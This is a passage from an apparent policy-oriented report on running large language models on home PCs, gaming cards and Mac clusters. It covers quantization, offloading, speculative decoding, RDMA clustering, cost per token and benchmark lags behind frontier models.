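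Quantization can also change a model's behavior in ways that scores don't show. Lian and colleagues found that quantized models often reason at greater length before they answer, going back over steps they have already checked. With the better methods, the increase at 4 bits was mostly 4–14%. At 3 bits, Qwen3-4B wrote almost four times as much in the worst cases. The extra text can cancel the gain in speed. On one set of reasoning problems, the 4-bit version produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast but took slightly longer to finish, 292 seconds against 285. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a coding agent, a program that lets a model write, run and correct code, can keep its final score at 4 bits while using its tools differently and failing in different ways.

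Two-bit models may become usable. In *E8-QAT* (2026), after quantization-aware training at 2 bits, a model matched its 16-bit version on the 2025 AIME, with three attempts allowed per problem. But with Llama 3.1, the same method raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 9.0 at 16 bits to 13.8 at 2 bits. For most models, then, 4 bits is about as low as a home user can go without a real loss of quality, so a 32-billion-parameter model needs at least about 16 GB of memory.

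### Offloading and mixture-of-experts models

Offloading means keeping part of a model in ordinary memory or on disk when video memory is too small. It is slow for a conventional model because the computer has to read every parameter for every token. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits might have 20 GB on an RTX 4090 and 15 GB in ordinary memory at 80 GB/s. Reading the part on the card takes 0.02 seconds and reading the rest takes 0.19, so the model can generate at most about five tokens per second. If the whole model fitted on the card, the limit would be nearly 30.

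Mixture-of-experts models lose much less speed when they don't fit on the card. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, so at 4 bits the computer reads about 6.5 GB per token. Reading all of it from ordinary memory at 77 GB/s would limit the model to 12 tokens per second. Yang and colleagues measured 22 to 25 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 with their program FreeToken. Successive tokens tend to use many of the same experts, so FreeToken keeps the most recently used ones on the card. The card had room for only 11% of the experts, but they supplied 61% of the reads. That left about 2.5 GB per token to read from ordinary memory, which raises the limit to around 30 tokens per second.

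When an expert is not on the card, the program can either copy it there or have the main processor run it from ordinary memory. Both options use the same memory, so FreeToken measures the machine's speeds and divides the missing experts between the card and the processor accordingly. On the RTX 5090 system, which copies at 53 GB/s, the card gets about two thirds of them. On a laptop with a slower link, the card gets only a quarter.

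These RTX 5090 figures come from a rented server that the team limited to the memory speed of a home PC. A real desktop with the same card and a Ryzen 9 processor was 4% slower in the test they repeated, so the imitation seems fair. But that desktop had 192 GB of ordinary memory. The experts of DeepSeek-V4-Flash take about 140 GB, while most gaming PCs have 16 or 32 GB, and the memory shortage makes adding more expensive. A laptop with an 8 GB RTX 4060 and 32 GB of ordinary memory may be more typical. It ran Qwen3.6-35B, a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, at 39 tokens per second. More than a third of the PCs in the Steam survey have 8 GB cards, so far more people could run models of this kind than the count of 39 million larger cards implies.

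Other programs running on a PC can slow an offloaded model. *APTO* (Zhong, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested offloaded models on a PC with a 16 GB RTX 5080, a Core Ultra 9 processor and 96 GB of memory while it compiled software. With a common approach that fixes in advance which experts the processor handles, each token took 3.6 times as long as on an idle PC, because the graphics card had to wait for the busy processor. In the paper's own program, the processor and the card take experts from opposite ends of a queue, and whichever finishes first takes the next one. On average, it generated text 1.5 times as fast as existing programs on an idle PC and 3.5 times as fast on a busy one. Coding agents cause this kind of conflict because the tools they call run on the processor.

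Faster ordinary memory helps a lot, but it requires server parts. In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) paired one or two RTX 5090s with two server processors, which have many more memory channels than a desktop chip. The machine ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, at 28 tokens per second at 4 bits and 21.5 at its original 8 bits. A rich hobbyist could own such a machine, but few households would.

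As a last resort, a program can read parts of a model from disk as it runs. In *DeepInfer-Mac*, Haorui Li (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with about 750 billion parameters, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The compressed model takes up 338 gibibytes (GiB, slightly larger than gigabytes) on disk. About 7.6 GiB of it stays in memory permanently, and the program fetches experts as the router selects them, 240 out of 15,360 for each token. The program also predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them early, which increased speed by 21% in a controlled comparison. In ordinary use the laptop generated 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take between 12 and 40 minutes. Li did not measure how much quality the model lost from compressing its experts to between 2 and 4 bits per weight.

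### Compressing the cache and guessing ahead

The cache can be quantized like the parameters. Storing it at 8 bits halves it, and Knoop and Holtmann cite tests in which models kept more than 99% of their accuracy. On the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti and 5070 Ti, this made room for texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens that would not otherwise have fitted. It also speeds up writing, but more modestly. In the earlier example of an RTX 4090 with an 8 GB cache, the card would read 20 GB per token instead of 24, raising the ceiling from about 42 tokens per second to 50. Going much below 8 bits is harder, and *PackKV* describes the savings from quantizing the cache as limited if the model is to stay close to its original accuracy.

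Speculative decoding reduces how often the computer must read the model's many gigabytes of parameters. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. When most guesses are right, one reading of the parameters yields several tokens. With the usual checking rules, the quality is the same as if the large model had generated every token.

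Guessing tokens ahead helps offloaded mixture-of-experts models less, because each guessed token may need different experts and the computer has to fetch them all for the check. In a test in *SpecFit* (2026), one RTX 4090 running a model too large for its memory wrote 2.67 tokens per second without guessing. EAGLE-3, an established guessing method, produced 4.3 tokens per round, but a round took 3.5 times as long as writing one token the ordinary way, so the speed rose only to 3.29 tokens per second. SpecFit accounts for the time needed to fetch experts and makes fewer guesses. It reached 3.89 tokens per second, and 6.70 when the card also kept recently used experts.

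*CCAMoE* (2026) avoids the separate small model by making the guesses with whichever experts are already on the card. On an RTX 4090 it was about twice as fast as the best rival program, and nine out of ten requests to a Qwen model ran at 38 tokens per second or better. On the older RTX 3080 the gain was only 20–34%.

### Long inputs, many users and agents

All these techniques mainly help one person who asks a short question and waits for the answer. The computer has to process the whole prompt before writing anything, and a long prompt removes the advantage of a mixture-of-experts model. Each token needs only a few experts, but thousands of tokens together need nearly all of them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the computer has to send about 140 GB to the card for each large chunk of the prompt. Yang and colleagues estimate that this takes two seconds on an RTX 5090 system, five on an RTX 4090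 and ten or more on many laptops. The longest wait for a first token with FreeToken was 44 seconds. Each of the three main rival programs took more than 150 seconds at least once, and one took almost 16 minutes. Some agent software times out after two minutes without a response. On Haorui Li's laptop, a prompt of 3,764 tokens, or a few pages of text, took more than five minutes.

The 32-billion-parameter model also needs about 34 GB of cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, more than an RTX 5090's entire memory. Storing the cache at 8 bits reduces it to 17 GB, but the cache and the 16 GB of parameters together still slightly exceed the card's memory.

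Serving several people at once raises the same difficulty. A data center uses each reading of the parameters for many users, but *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) explains that every request still needs its own cache. The 16 GB left over on an RTX 5090 would give four users about 15,000 tokens each. With offloaded mixture-of-experts models, requests mostly can't share readings either, because they use different experts. Wang and colleagues recovered some of this sharing by alternating between two groups of requests, which raised total output by half.

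Gaming cards work better with small models and short prompts. Knoop and Holtmann tested them with up to 256 simultaneous requests and found them good enough for most uses in a small business, apart from quick answers about long documents. Osman claims that his eight RTX 3090s can run about 15 agents in parallel with a 27-billion-parameter model, though he gives no speeds.

Agents use models heavily and give them long inputs. A coding agent reads files, runs tests and sends the results back to the model, so the input grows with every step. In one trial by Yang and colleagues, sessions with an agent that started its own helpers grew to between 56,000 and 65,000 tokens. Agent software also deletes old tool results to save space. With many recent models, this invalidates part of the stored state, so the computer has to process thousands of tokens again.

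Yang and colleagues assume that a coding agent reads nine tokens for each one it writes, based on records of real agents. An agent that writes a million tokens would therefore read nine million, many of them repeats that a good cache can skip. An RTX 5090 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 24 tokens per second would need nearly 12 hours for the writing alone, and the MacBook Air, at half a token per second, would need 23 days.

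## Macs and other machines with large shared memory

A gaming PC has a small amount of fast memory on the graphics card and a large amount of slow memory beside the main processor. Macs with Apple's own chips have a single pool, called unified memory, that the processor and the graphics unit share. The graphics unit can read the whole pool at full speed, so a model that fits in a Mac's memory needs no offloading.

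The way memory chips connect to a graphics card limits how much memory it can have. The RTX 5090 has 512 data lines to its memory, each carrying 28 billion bits per second, or about 1,800 GB/s in total. Each memory chip uses 32 lines and holds 2 GB, so the card has sixteen chips and 32 GB. Apple's M5 Max also has 512 lines, but it uses the kind of memory found in phones and laptops. This memory carries only 9.6 billion bits per second on each line but stores much more per line, so the M5 Max reaches 614 GB/s and supports up to 128 GB. The M5 Ultra, which joins two M5 Max chips, reads memory at 1,200 GB/s and is sold with up to 512 GB (Apple, 2026).

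Nvidia and AMD make similar machines with half as many data lines as the M5 Max. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a small desktop computer for AI developers, built around the GB10 chip. Several makers sell mini PCs with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip, code-named Strix Halo. Both have at most 128 GB of shared memory.

The table sets aside a quarter of the memory for the cache, the operating system and the overhead in real 4-bit files. The last column gives the maximum speed from the formula for a mixture-of-experts model that reads 16 GB per token, such as one with a trillion parameters and 32 billion active. This column is for comparing memory speeds, since no machine in the table can hold a model that large.

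| Machine | Memory | Memory speed | Price in US dollars | Largest model at 4 bits | Writing limit at 16 GB per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 1,999 at its 2025 launch, without the PC | 48 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 7,399 | 190 billion | 38 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 11,299 | 380 billion | 75 |
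| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 22,299 | 770 billion | 75 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 4,699 in February 2026 | 190 billion | 17 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | about 2,200 in early 2026 | 190 billion | 16 |

The Mac prices are from late 2026, and the two lowest prices for 128 GB are probably out of date. Nvidia's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) raised the DGX Spark's price from $3,999 because of the memory shortage. By the time Tom's Hardware published *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*, a Dell machine nearly identical to the DGX Spark cost $10,000. The AMD price comes from Starry Hope's *The DGX Spark and the Reality of Local AI Hardware in 2026* (2026), which mentions a $2,199 mini PC as the DGX Spark's cheaper rival.

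### What Apple sells, and what it withdrew

Apple stopped selling its largest-memory configurations for part of 2026, then brought them back at much higher prices. In March 2025 a Mac Studio with the older M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory cost $9,499, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Apple dropped that option in March 2026 and the 256 GB one by May, which left only 96 GB. It also stopped selling the Mac mini, its cheapest desktop, with 32 or 64 GB, as MacRumors' *Apple Cuts More Mac Studio and Mac Mini RAM Options* (2026) reported. In late June it raised prices across most of its range.

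The M5 Ultra went on sale in September with 96 or 256 GB, and the 512 GB version followed in late October. Going from 96 to 512 GB cost $4,000 on the M3 Ultra, about $10 per added gigabyte, and costs $15,500 on the M5 Ultra, about $37 per added gigabyte. Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, points out that two 256 GB machines are cheaper than one with 512 GB.

The MacBook Pro's maximum memory has been 128 GB since at least May 2024. Only the most expensive M5 Max offers that much, according to Engadget's *Apple's new MacBook Pro tops out at $15K* (2026), while the M5 Pro version stops at 64 GB. The price in the table is for the 16-inch model with the new touchscreen and 2 terabytes of storage. Choosing the older screen lowers the price by about $400. A Mac Studio with the same chip, memory and storage costs $5,899, according to Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio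 (M5 Ultra) review*.

### Fast writing and slow reading

Memory speed limits how fast a machine generates text, while arithmetic speed limits how fast it processes a prompt. Macs are weaker in arithmetic speed than in memory speed. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, cites figures from Exo Labs, a company that makes software for linking computers, of 26 trillion FLOP/s for the M3 Ultra and 100 trillion for the DGX Spark, though the Mac's memory is three times as fast. An RTX 5090 can do about 420 trillion at 16 bits.

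The M5 chips narrowed this gap. Apple added matrix multiplication circuits to each graphics core and claims that the M5 Ultra's peak speed for AI arithmetic is 4.3 times that of the M3 Ultra. That would put the M5 Ultra at about 110 trillion FLOP/s.

These speeds set a minimum time for reading an input. At two FLOP per active parameter, a model with 32 billion active parameters needs 64 billion FLOP per token, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for an input of 100,000 tokens. The M3 Ultra would need at least four minutes and the M5 Ultra about one minute. An RTX 5090 could do the arithmetic in 15 seconds if the model fit in its memory.

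Real machines take longer. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) measured both phases with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a mixture-of-experts programming model with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. At 8 bits the model used about 90 GB of memory, nearly three times what an RTX 5090 has. The times in this table are calculated from the measured speeds.

| Length of input | Reading speed (tokens per second) | Time to read the input | Writing speed (tokens per second) | Time to write 500 tokens |
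|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 754 | 5 seconds | 79 | 6 seconds |
| 16,000 | 1,802 | 9 seconds | 74 | 7 seconds |
| 32,000 | 1,887 | 17 seconds | 69 | 7 seconds |
| 64,000 | 1,432 | 45 seconds | 48 | 10 seconds |

For a short question, reading takes about as long as writing. At 64,000 tokens, a normal size for a coding agent's session, reading takes more than four times as long. With so few active parameters, the M5 Max's arithmetic speed would in theory allow reading at about 9,000 tokens per second, and the program reached at most a fifth of that. A small site ran this test, but SomeOddCodeGuy's *A New Toy* reports similar speeds for a different Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters on an M5 Max laptop, with 1,453 tokens per second for reading and 68 for writing.

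Comparisons between makers also show that memory speed alone doesn't determine performance. Tom's Hardware ran the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a GB10 machine and on a Mac Studio with the older M4 Max. The Mac had about twice the memory speed but generated text only about 1.5 times as fast. In a longer job, the GB10 machine finished first and used less electricity because it processed the prompt so much faster.

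The M5 Ultra reversed that result. When Tom's Hardware replayed recorded agent sessions, which consist mostly of reading input, the new Mac took just under half as long as Dell's GB10 machine and used 16% less energy. Both machines ran llama.cpp, and the site thought other software might suit the GB10 better.

Exo Labs combined the strengths of the two designs by having a DGX Spark process the prompt and send the cache to a Mac Studio, which generated the answer. The Spark works through the layers in order, so it can send the cache for the early layers over an ordinary network cable while it computes the later ones.

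### Splitting a model between several Macs

A model too large for one Mac can run on several. The simpler way to divide it is by layers. With two Macs, the first holds the first half of the layers, the second holds the rest, and each token passes through them in turn. The first Mac sends little data, only the list of numbers that represents the token. In DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, that list has 7,168 numbers and takes 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. With a single user, one Mac always waits while the other works, so the second Mac adds memory but not speed.

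The alternative, often called tensor parallelism, splits every layer's parameters among the Macs. They all compute at once, then combine their results before the next step. Each Mac reads only its share of the parameters, so in principle two Macs generate text twice as fast as one.

The Macs have to exchange results about twice per layer, or about 122 times per token for DeepSeek-V3.1's 61 layers. Each 14-kilobyte message takes about 2 microseconds to send over a Thunderbolt 5 cable, which in practice carries 50 to 60 gigabits per second. Latency adds a much longer delay to every exchange.

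Remote direct memory access (RDMA) reduces that delay by letting one machine write directly into another's memory, without the operating system's network software handling and copying each message. Data centers have long used RDMA, and Apple made it available over Thunderbolt 5 in macOS 26.2, released in December 2025. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) reports that the delay fell from 300 microseconds to under 50.

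At 300 microseconds each, 122 exchanges add 37 milliseconds to every token, compared with 6 milliseconds at 50 microseconds each. One M3 Ultra generated 21.1 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V3.1, or one every 47 milliseconds. The middle two columns show the speeds these figures imply if the work divided perfectly. The last column shows the speeds measured in Geerling's test, as AppleInsider reported them.

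| Number of Macs | Estimate with a 300-microsecond delay (tokens per second) | Estimate with a 50-microsecond delay | Measured with RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 21.1 |
| 2 | 17 | 34 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 21 | 56 | 32.5 |

Without RDMA, the longer delay between Macs would make a model run slower on two than on one, and four would only match the speed of one. RDMA makes adding Macs useful, but four ran only about one and a half times as fast as one, probably because some of the work can't be split between machines. Apple claims that four of its newer machines run up to three times as fast as one.

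Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* found a bigger improvement: Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from 5 tokens per second on a standard connection to 25 with RDMA. That speedup would be consistent with a delay of more than a millisecond per exchange on the standard connection, so the benefit of RDMA depends heavily on how slow the original connection was.

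MLX and Exo are the main programs for running a model across several Macs. MLX is Apple's open-source framework for running and training models on its chips, and Exo, from Exo Labs, uses MLX to divide a model among connected Macs. The popular llama.cpp can also use several machines, but when Geerling tested it, it divided models by layers, lacked RDMA, and generally slowed down as he added machines.

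Nvidia (2026) describes linking two of its small DGX Spark computers at 200 gigabits per second for a combined 256 GB of memory, which is still too little to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter.

### Models with about a trillion parameters

Geerling, an engineer who publishes hardware tests, borrowed four M3 Ultra Mac Studios from Apple, two with 512 GB of memory and two with 256 GB. Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 32 billion active parameters, takes up more than 600 GB, too much for any single Mac. In October 2026, Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* reported a test of Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from Meta, on four M5 Ultra machines. The model has 816 billion parameters, about 42 billion of them active, according to the German news report *Apple und Meta machen gemeinsame Sache*.

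| Model | Machines | Writing speed (tokens per second) | Hardware price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2 M3 Ultra | 21.6 | about $23,400 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4 M3 Ultra | 28.3 | about $39,600 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4 M5 Ultra | 36.7 | $45,200 with 256 GB each, $89,200 with 512 GB each |

Each price is the sum of the individual machines' prices, and the first row assumes the two 512 GB models. The exact speed for Muse Spark Open comes from KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), a Korean report on Apple's test, and applies to a text of 8,192 tokens. All three speeds are faster than most people read. They don't measure how long the machines take to read a long input, which matters more for agents.

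Geerling's Macs each used less than 250 watts, and a comment quoted in the forum thread *macOS 26.2 adds Infiniband over Thunderbolt support* gives an average of 500 watts for a whole cluster. That is about as much as one powerful gaming PC uses under load, so the cluster can run from an ordinary wall socket.

Geerling ran his Mac cluster on prerelease software, and some programs crashed the Macs or failed to load a model. He found no Thunderbolt 5 switch on the market, so every Mac has to be cabled to every other Mac, which takes six cables for four machines. He had not seen a cluster with RDMA larger than four Macs.

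### The cost per token

If Geerling's four-Mac cluster ran continuously for three years at 28.3 tokens per second, it would generate about 2.7 billion tokens. The hardware would cost about $15 per million tokens, and electricity would add $1 at 500 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who used the cluster for two hours a day would pay about $180 per million.

Moonshot charged about $2.50 per million output tokens when it released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Even in constant use, the home cluster costs six times as much per token, mainly because a data center spreads each reading of the parameters over many users. Someone who already owned the Macs would save about $1.50 per million tokens by using them instead of Moonshot's service. At that rate, the savings would take 30 years to cover the price of the Macs.

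The forum comment concludes the opposite, that a home cluster is far cheaper. But it compares the cluster with a cloud service that charges $168 per million tokens written, a price for a top closed model, not for Kimi K2. A cluster could cost less per token by serving several users at once, though a household rarely has enough requests for that.

### Who can afford these machines

Few people will buy a cluster to save money. The usual reasons for buying one are privacy, freedom from a provider's limits and outages, and enthusiasm for the technology. *Apple und Meta machen gemeinsame Sache* describes two 512 GB Macs as hardly affordable for private users. Geerling, whose cluster was on loan, wrote that he could not justify the expense of it.

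More people can afford a single machine. Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, called the 256 GB model "a dream machine for local AI agents." Software developers, small companies and well-paid enthusiasts can buy one for about $11,000, or a 128 GB Mac Studio for about half that. Demand for the M5 Ultra exceeded supply in late 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported waits of 13 to 15 weeks.

Apple does not publish sales by memory size. Most of the roughly 100 million Macs in use probably have between 8 and 24 GB, shared with the operating system, so they hold smaller models than a good gaming card does. The number of households that can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters entirely in fast memory must be a tiny fraction of the 39 million that have larger graphics cards. Price is much less of an obstacle for a company, a university group or a criminal gang, which could run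 a private copy of a trillion-parameter model for about the price of a car.

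## How far models that run at home trail the frontier

A model that fits on a gaming card matters for policy only if it can do something useful or dangerous. One way to judge this is to measure how many months earlier a frontier model first scored as high on the same test. A lag of eight months means people can now run at home roughly what only the leading companies had eight months ago.

### A single gaming card in 2025

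In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far models that run on one top gaming card trail the frontier. It first estimated how large such a model could be. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, or about 22.4 GiB. Epoch AI set aside about 2 GiB for the software that runs the model and 6.6 GiB for the cache, which it assumed would hold 8,000 tokens at 8-bit precision. That leaves 13.8 GiB for the parameters, enough for 27 billion of them at 0.54 bytes each, a typical figure for 4-bit files. The RTX 5090 has room for about 40 billion. Epoch AI therefore set the limit at 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top gaming card and at 40 billion after that.

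The cache estimate is high for many recent models. At the rate given earlier for a typical 32-billion-parameter model, 8,000 tokens would take only about 1 GB at 8 bits. But Epoch AI noted that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output. Under its assumptions, the cache for that many tokens would take 15 GiB.

Epoch AI then compared the best models below the size limit with the best models of any kind on four measures.

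| Measure | What it consists of | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions with multiple choices | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU with ten choices per question | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from several tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | Votes by people who compare the answers of two unnamed models | 12.4 months |

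For each measure, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the scores of the best home-sized models over time and another to those of the frontier models. The lag is the average time between the two lines. Comparing individual models gives a similar lag. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, seven months earlier.

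The lag was longest on LMArena, perhaps because voters notice weaknesses that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. But home-sized models were catching up there, with scores rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be "somewhat longer." It also left out all models that need offloading. It thought that including them would probably have reduced the lag a little, but that they would run considerably slower.

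### Home-sized models in 2026

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits, may be the strongest model in autumn 2026 for a card with 24 or 32 GB of memory. Tom's Hardware chose it for *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, and hobbyists use it as the standard for new home models to beat.

The lag is easier to date for a slightly older model from the same family. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 in February 2026. Epoch AI lists it as Alibaba's hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, and a model of that size takes about 19 GB at 4 bits. The frontier passed that score around April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 147.3, so the lag was about ten months.

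That figure is quite uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the Qwen model runs from 141.0 to 151.4. OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached the bottom of that range in January 2025, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed the top only in November. A lag of three months to more than a year would fit the data.

The lag on this index may have been longer by April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Flash, the next version, scored 145.2, almost the same as its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 Pro raised the frontier to 159.4. That puts the Qwen model a year behind. But the 27-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released the same month is probably better, since it scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 43 for the 35-billion-parameter model in the same family.

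When size isn't limited, open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The need to fit on a gaming card seems to add about six months or more to the lag.

### Two years of models on one laptop

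*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The laptop became about 50% faster over the period, but its maximum memory stayed at 128 GB. To qualify, a model had to fit in memory and write at least five tokens per second. All scores are from version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

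| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion | 47 |

The drop in March 2025 looks like a mistake, because the better Qwen model from October still ran on the laptop. The article also concludes that intelligence on the laptop doubled every 10.7 months and projects an index score of about 75 by May 2027. The doubling time means little, because a model that scores 20 on a set of tests isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 10. The rise is real, though, and better hardware can explain hardly any of it.

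The scores are for full-precision models running in data centers. The article estimates that a 4-bit copy scores 1 to 3 points lower. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on the laptop only with most of its parameters at about 2 bits, which lowers its score a little more. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needs only about 15 GB, so it may well be the better model on the laptop. If so, a 24 GB gaming card gave its owner about the same AI ability in May 2026 as a laptop costing several thousand dollars. The laptop's extra memory would mainly have allowed the model to handle longer texts.

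Frontier models were well ahead of those that run at home. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60. The leading open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, both scored 54 and are too large to run on a gaming card or a single laptop.

These scores can't be used to date a model from the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks models on a different scale, the Progress Index.

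### Public tests, private tests and real work

Developers can train a model on the questions of a public benchmark, deliberately or because the questions have spread across the web, but they can't easily do this with a private benchmark, whose owner keeps the questions secret. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, checked how much this matters for open-weight models of all sizes. It set score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counted how many months after the first closed model the first open one reached each level. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 matched in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

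Open models trailed the frontier by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

Some of the difference between the public and private lags may come from how the tests are run. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host open models, so that the questions don't reach the developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could have raised the scores of closed models. Both effects would make the private lag look longer than it is. Even so, the lag measured on public tests is probably too short. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are public, and if the same ratio of private to public lag held for home-sized models, Epoch AI's seven-month estimate would become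 more than a year.

*Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026), a post on the blog Botmonster Tech, compares two models for coding at home. Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines, beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks and writes about 200 tokens per second on two old gaming cards. But in the first independent test on real programming work, it ranked below Qwen because it read the code and then didn't edit any files.

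Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that no single number can describe the gap. The subjects that benchmarks cover change every 12 to 18 months, and have moved from chat and mathematics to programming and now to fields such as law and accounting. Open models do well on subjects the industry has tested for a while, but he expects them to struggle more with the new ones, where training data is harder to get. He thinks leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than leading American ones do. Still, he regards their models as strong and calls it naive to think that benchmark tuning explains their success. When using them, he finds them less reliable with long inputs.

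### How many everyday questions a home model can answer

Much of what people ask an AI model doesn't require a frontier model. In *Intelligence per Watt*, a study from Stanford University and the company Together AI, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured how much by giving about a million questions to more than 20 models that can run on personal machines. Half the questions were real prompts to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. Each needed a single answer, with no further conversation. An answer to a reasoning or knowledge question counted as a success if it was correct, and a chat answer did if another model judged it at least as good as a reference answer.

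| Model | Share of questions answered successfully |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 50% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% |
| Best of all the local models for each question | 89% |

No user could get the study's headline result of 89%, because it assumes that someone knows in advance which of 20 models will answer each question correctly. Adding models raises the figure even if they are bad. On questions with ten choices, 20 models guessing at random would together include the right answer 88% of the time. The 71% for the best single model is fairer, up from 23% for the best local model of 2023, but that model requires a machine with far more memory than a gaming card. Performance on a typical card would be closer to the 60% of the 14-billion-parameter model, although newer models of that size have probably improved on it.

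The chat comparison is also less demanding than it sounds, because the reference answers came from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, whereas Saad-Falcon and colleagues name GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a web summary.

Home models did much better at conversation than at reasoning. The best one succeeded on 89% of the chat prompts and 65% of the general reasoning problems. On the same reasoning problems, gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a gaming card, scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 83%. Success also varied by subject, from above 93% in creative fields and the humanities to 60% in architecture and engineering, even with the best model chosen for each question.

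The million questions included no agent tasks or long documents, on which Saad-Falcon and colleagues say local models trail the frontier by up to 45 percentage points. In a smaller test in the same paper, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 38% of 80 command-line agent tasks on a Mac with 128 GB of memory and 40% on a server with eight H100s. On 165 research tasks that required tools, it scored 14% on the Mac and 16% on the server. The Mac took more than ten times as long but scored only about two points lower, so the low scores were mostly due to the model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran no closed models on these tasks, so the results do not show how far the model trails the frontier.

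### Why home-sized models improve so quickly

One cause is distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek then trained it further to imitate the reasoning in text generated by its much larger R1 model, and in January 2025 the result scored 62%, according to Epoch AI's data. The new model needed no more memory than the old one.

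Developers have also become better at training small models directly. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium and Phi-4 each have about 14 billion parameters, but Phi-3 Medium scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in April 2024 and Phi-4 scored 57.5% that December. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* credits such progress to better training data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

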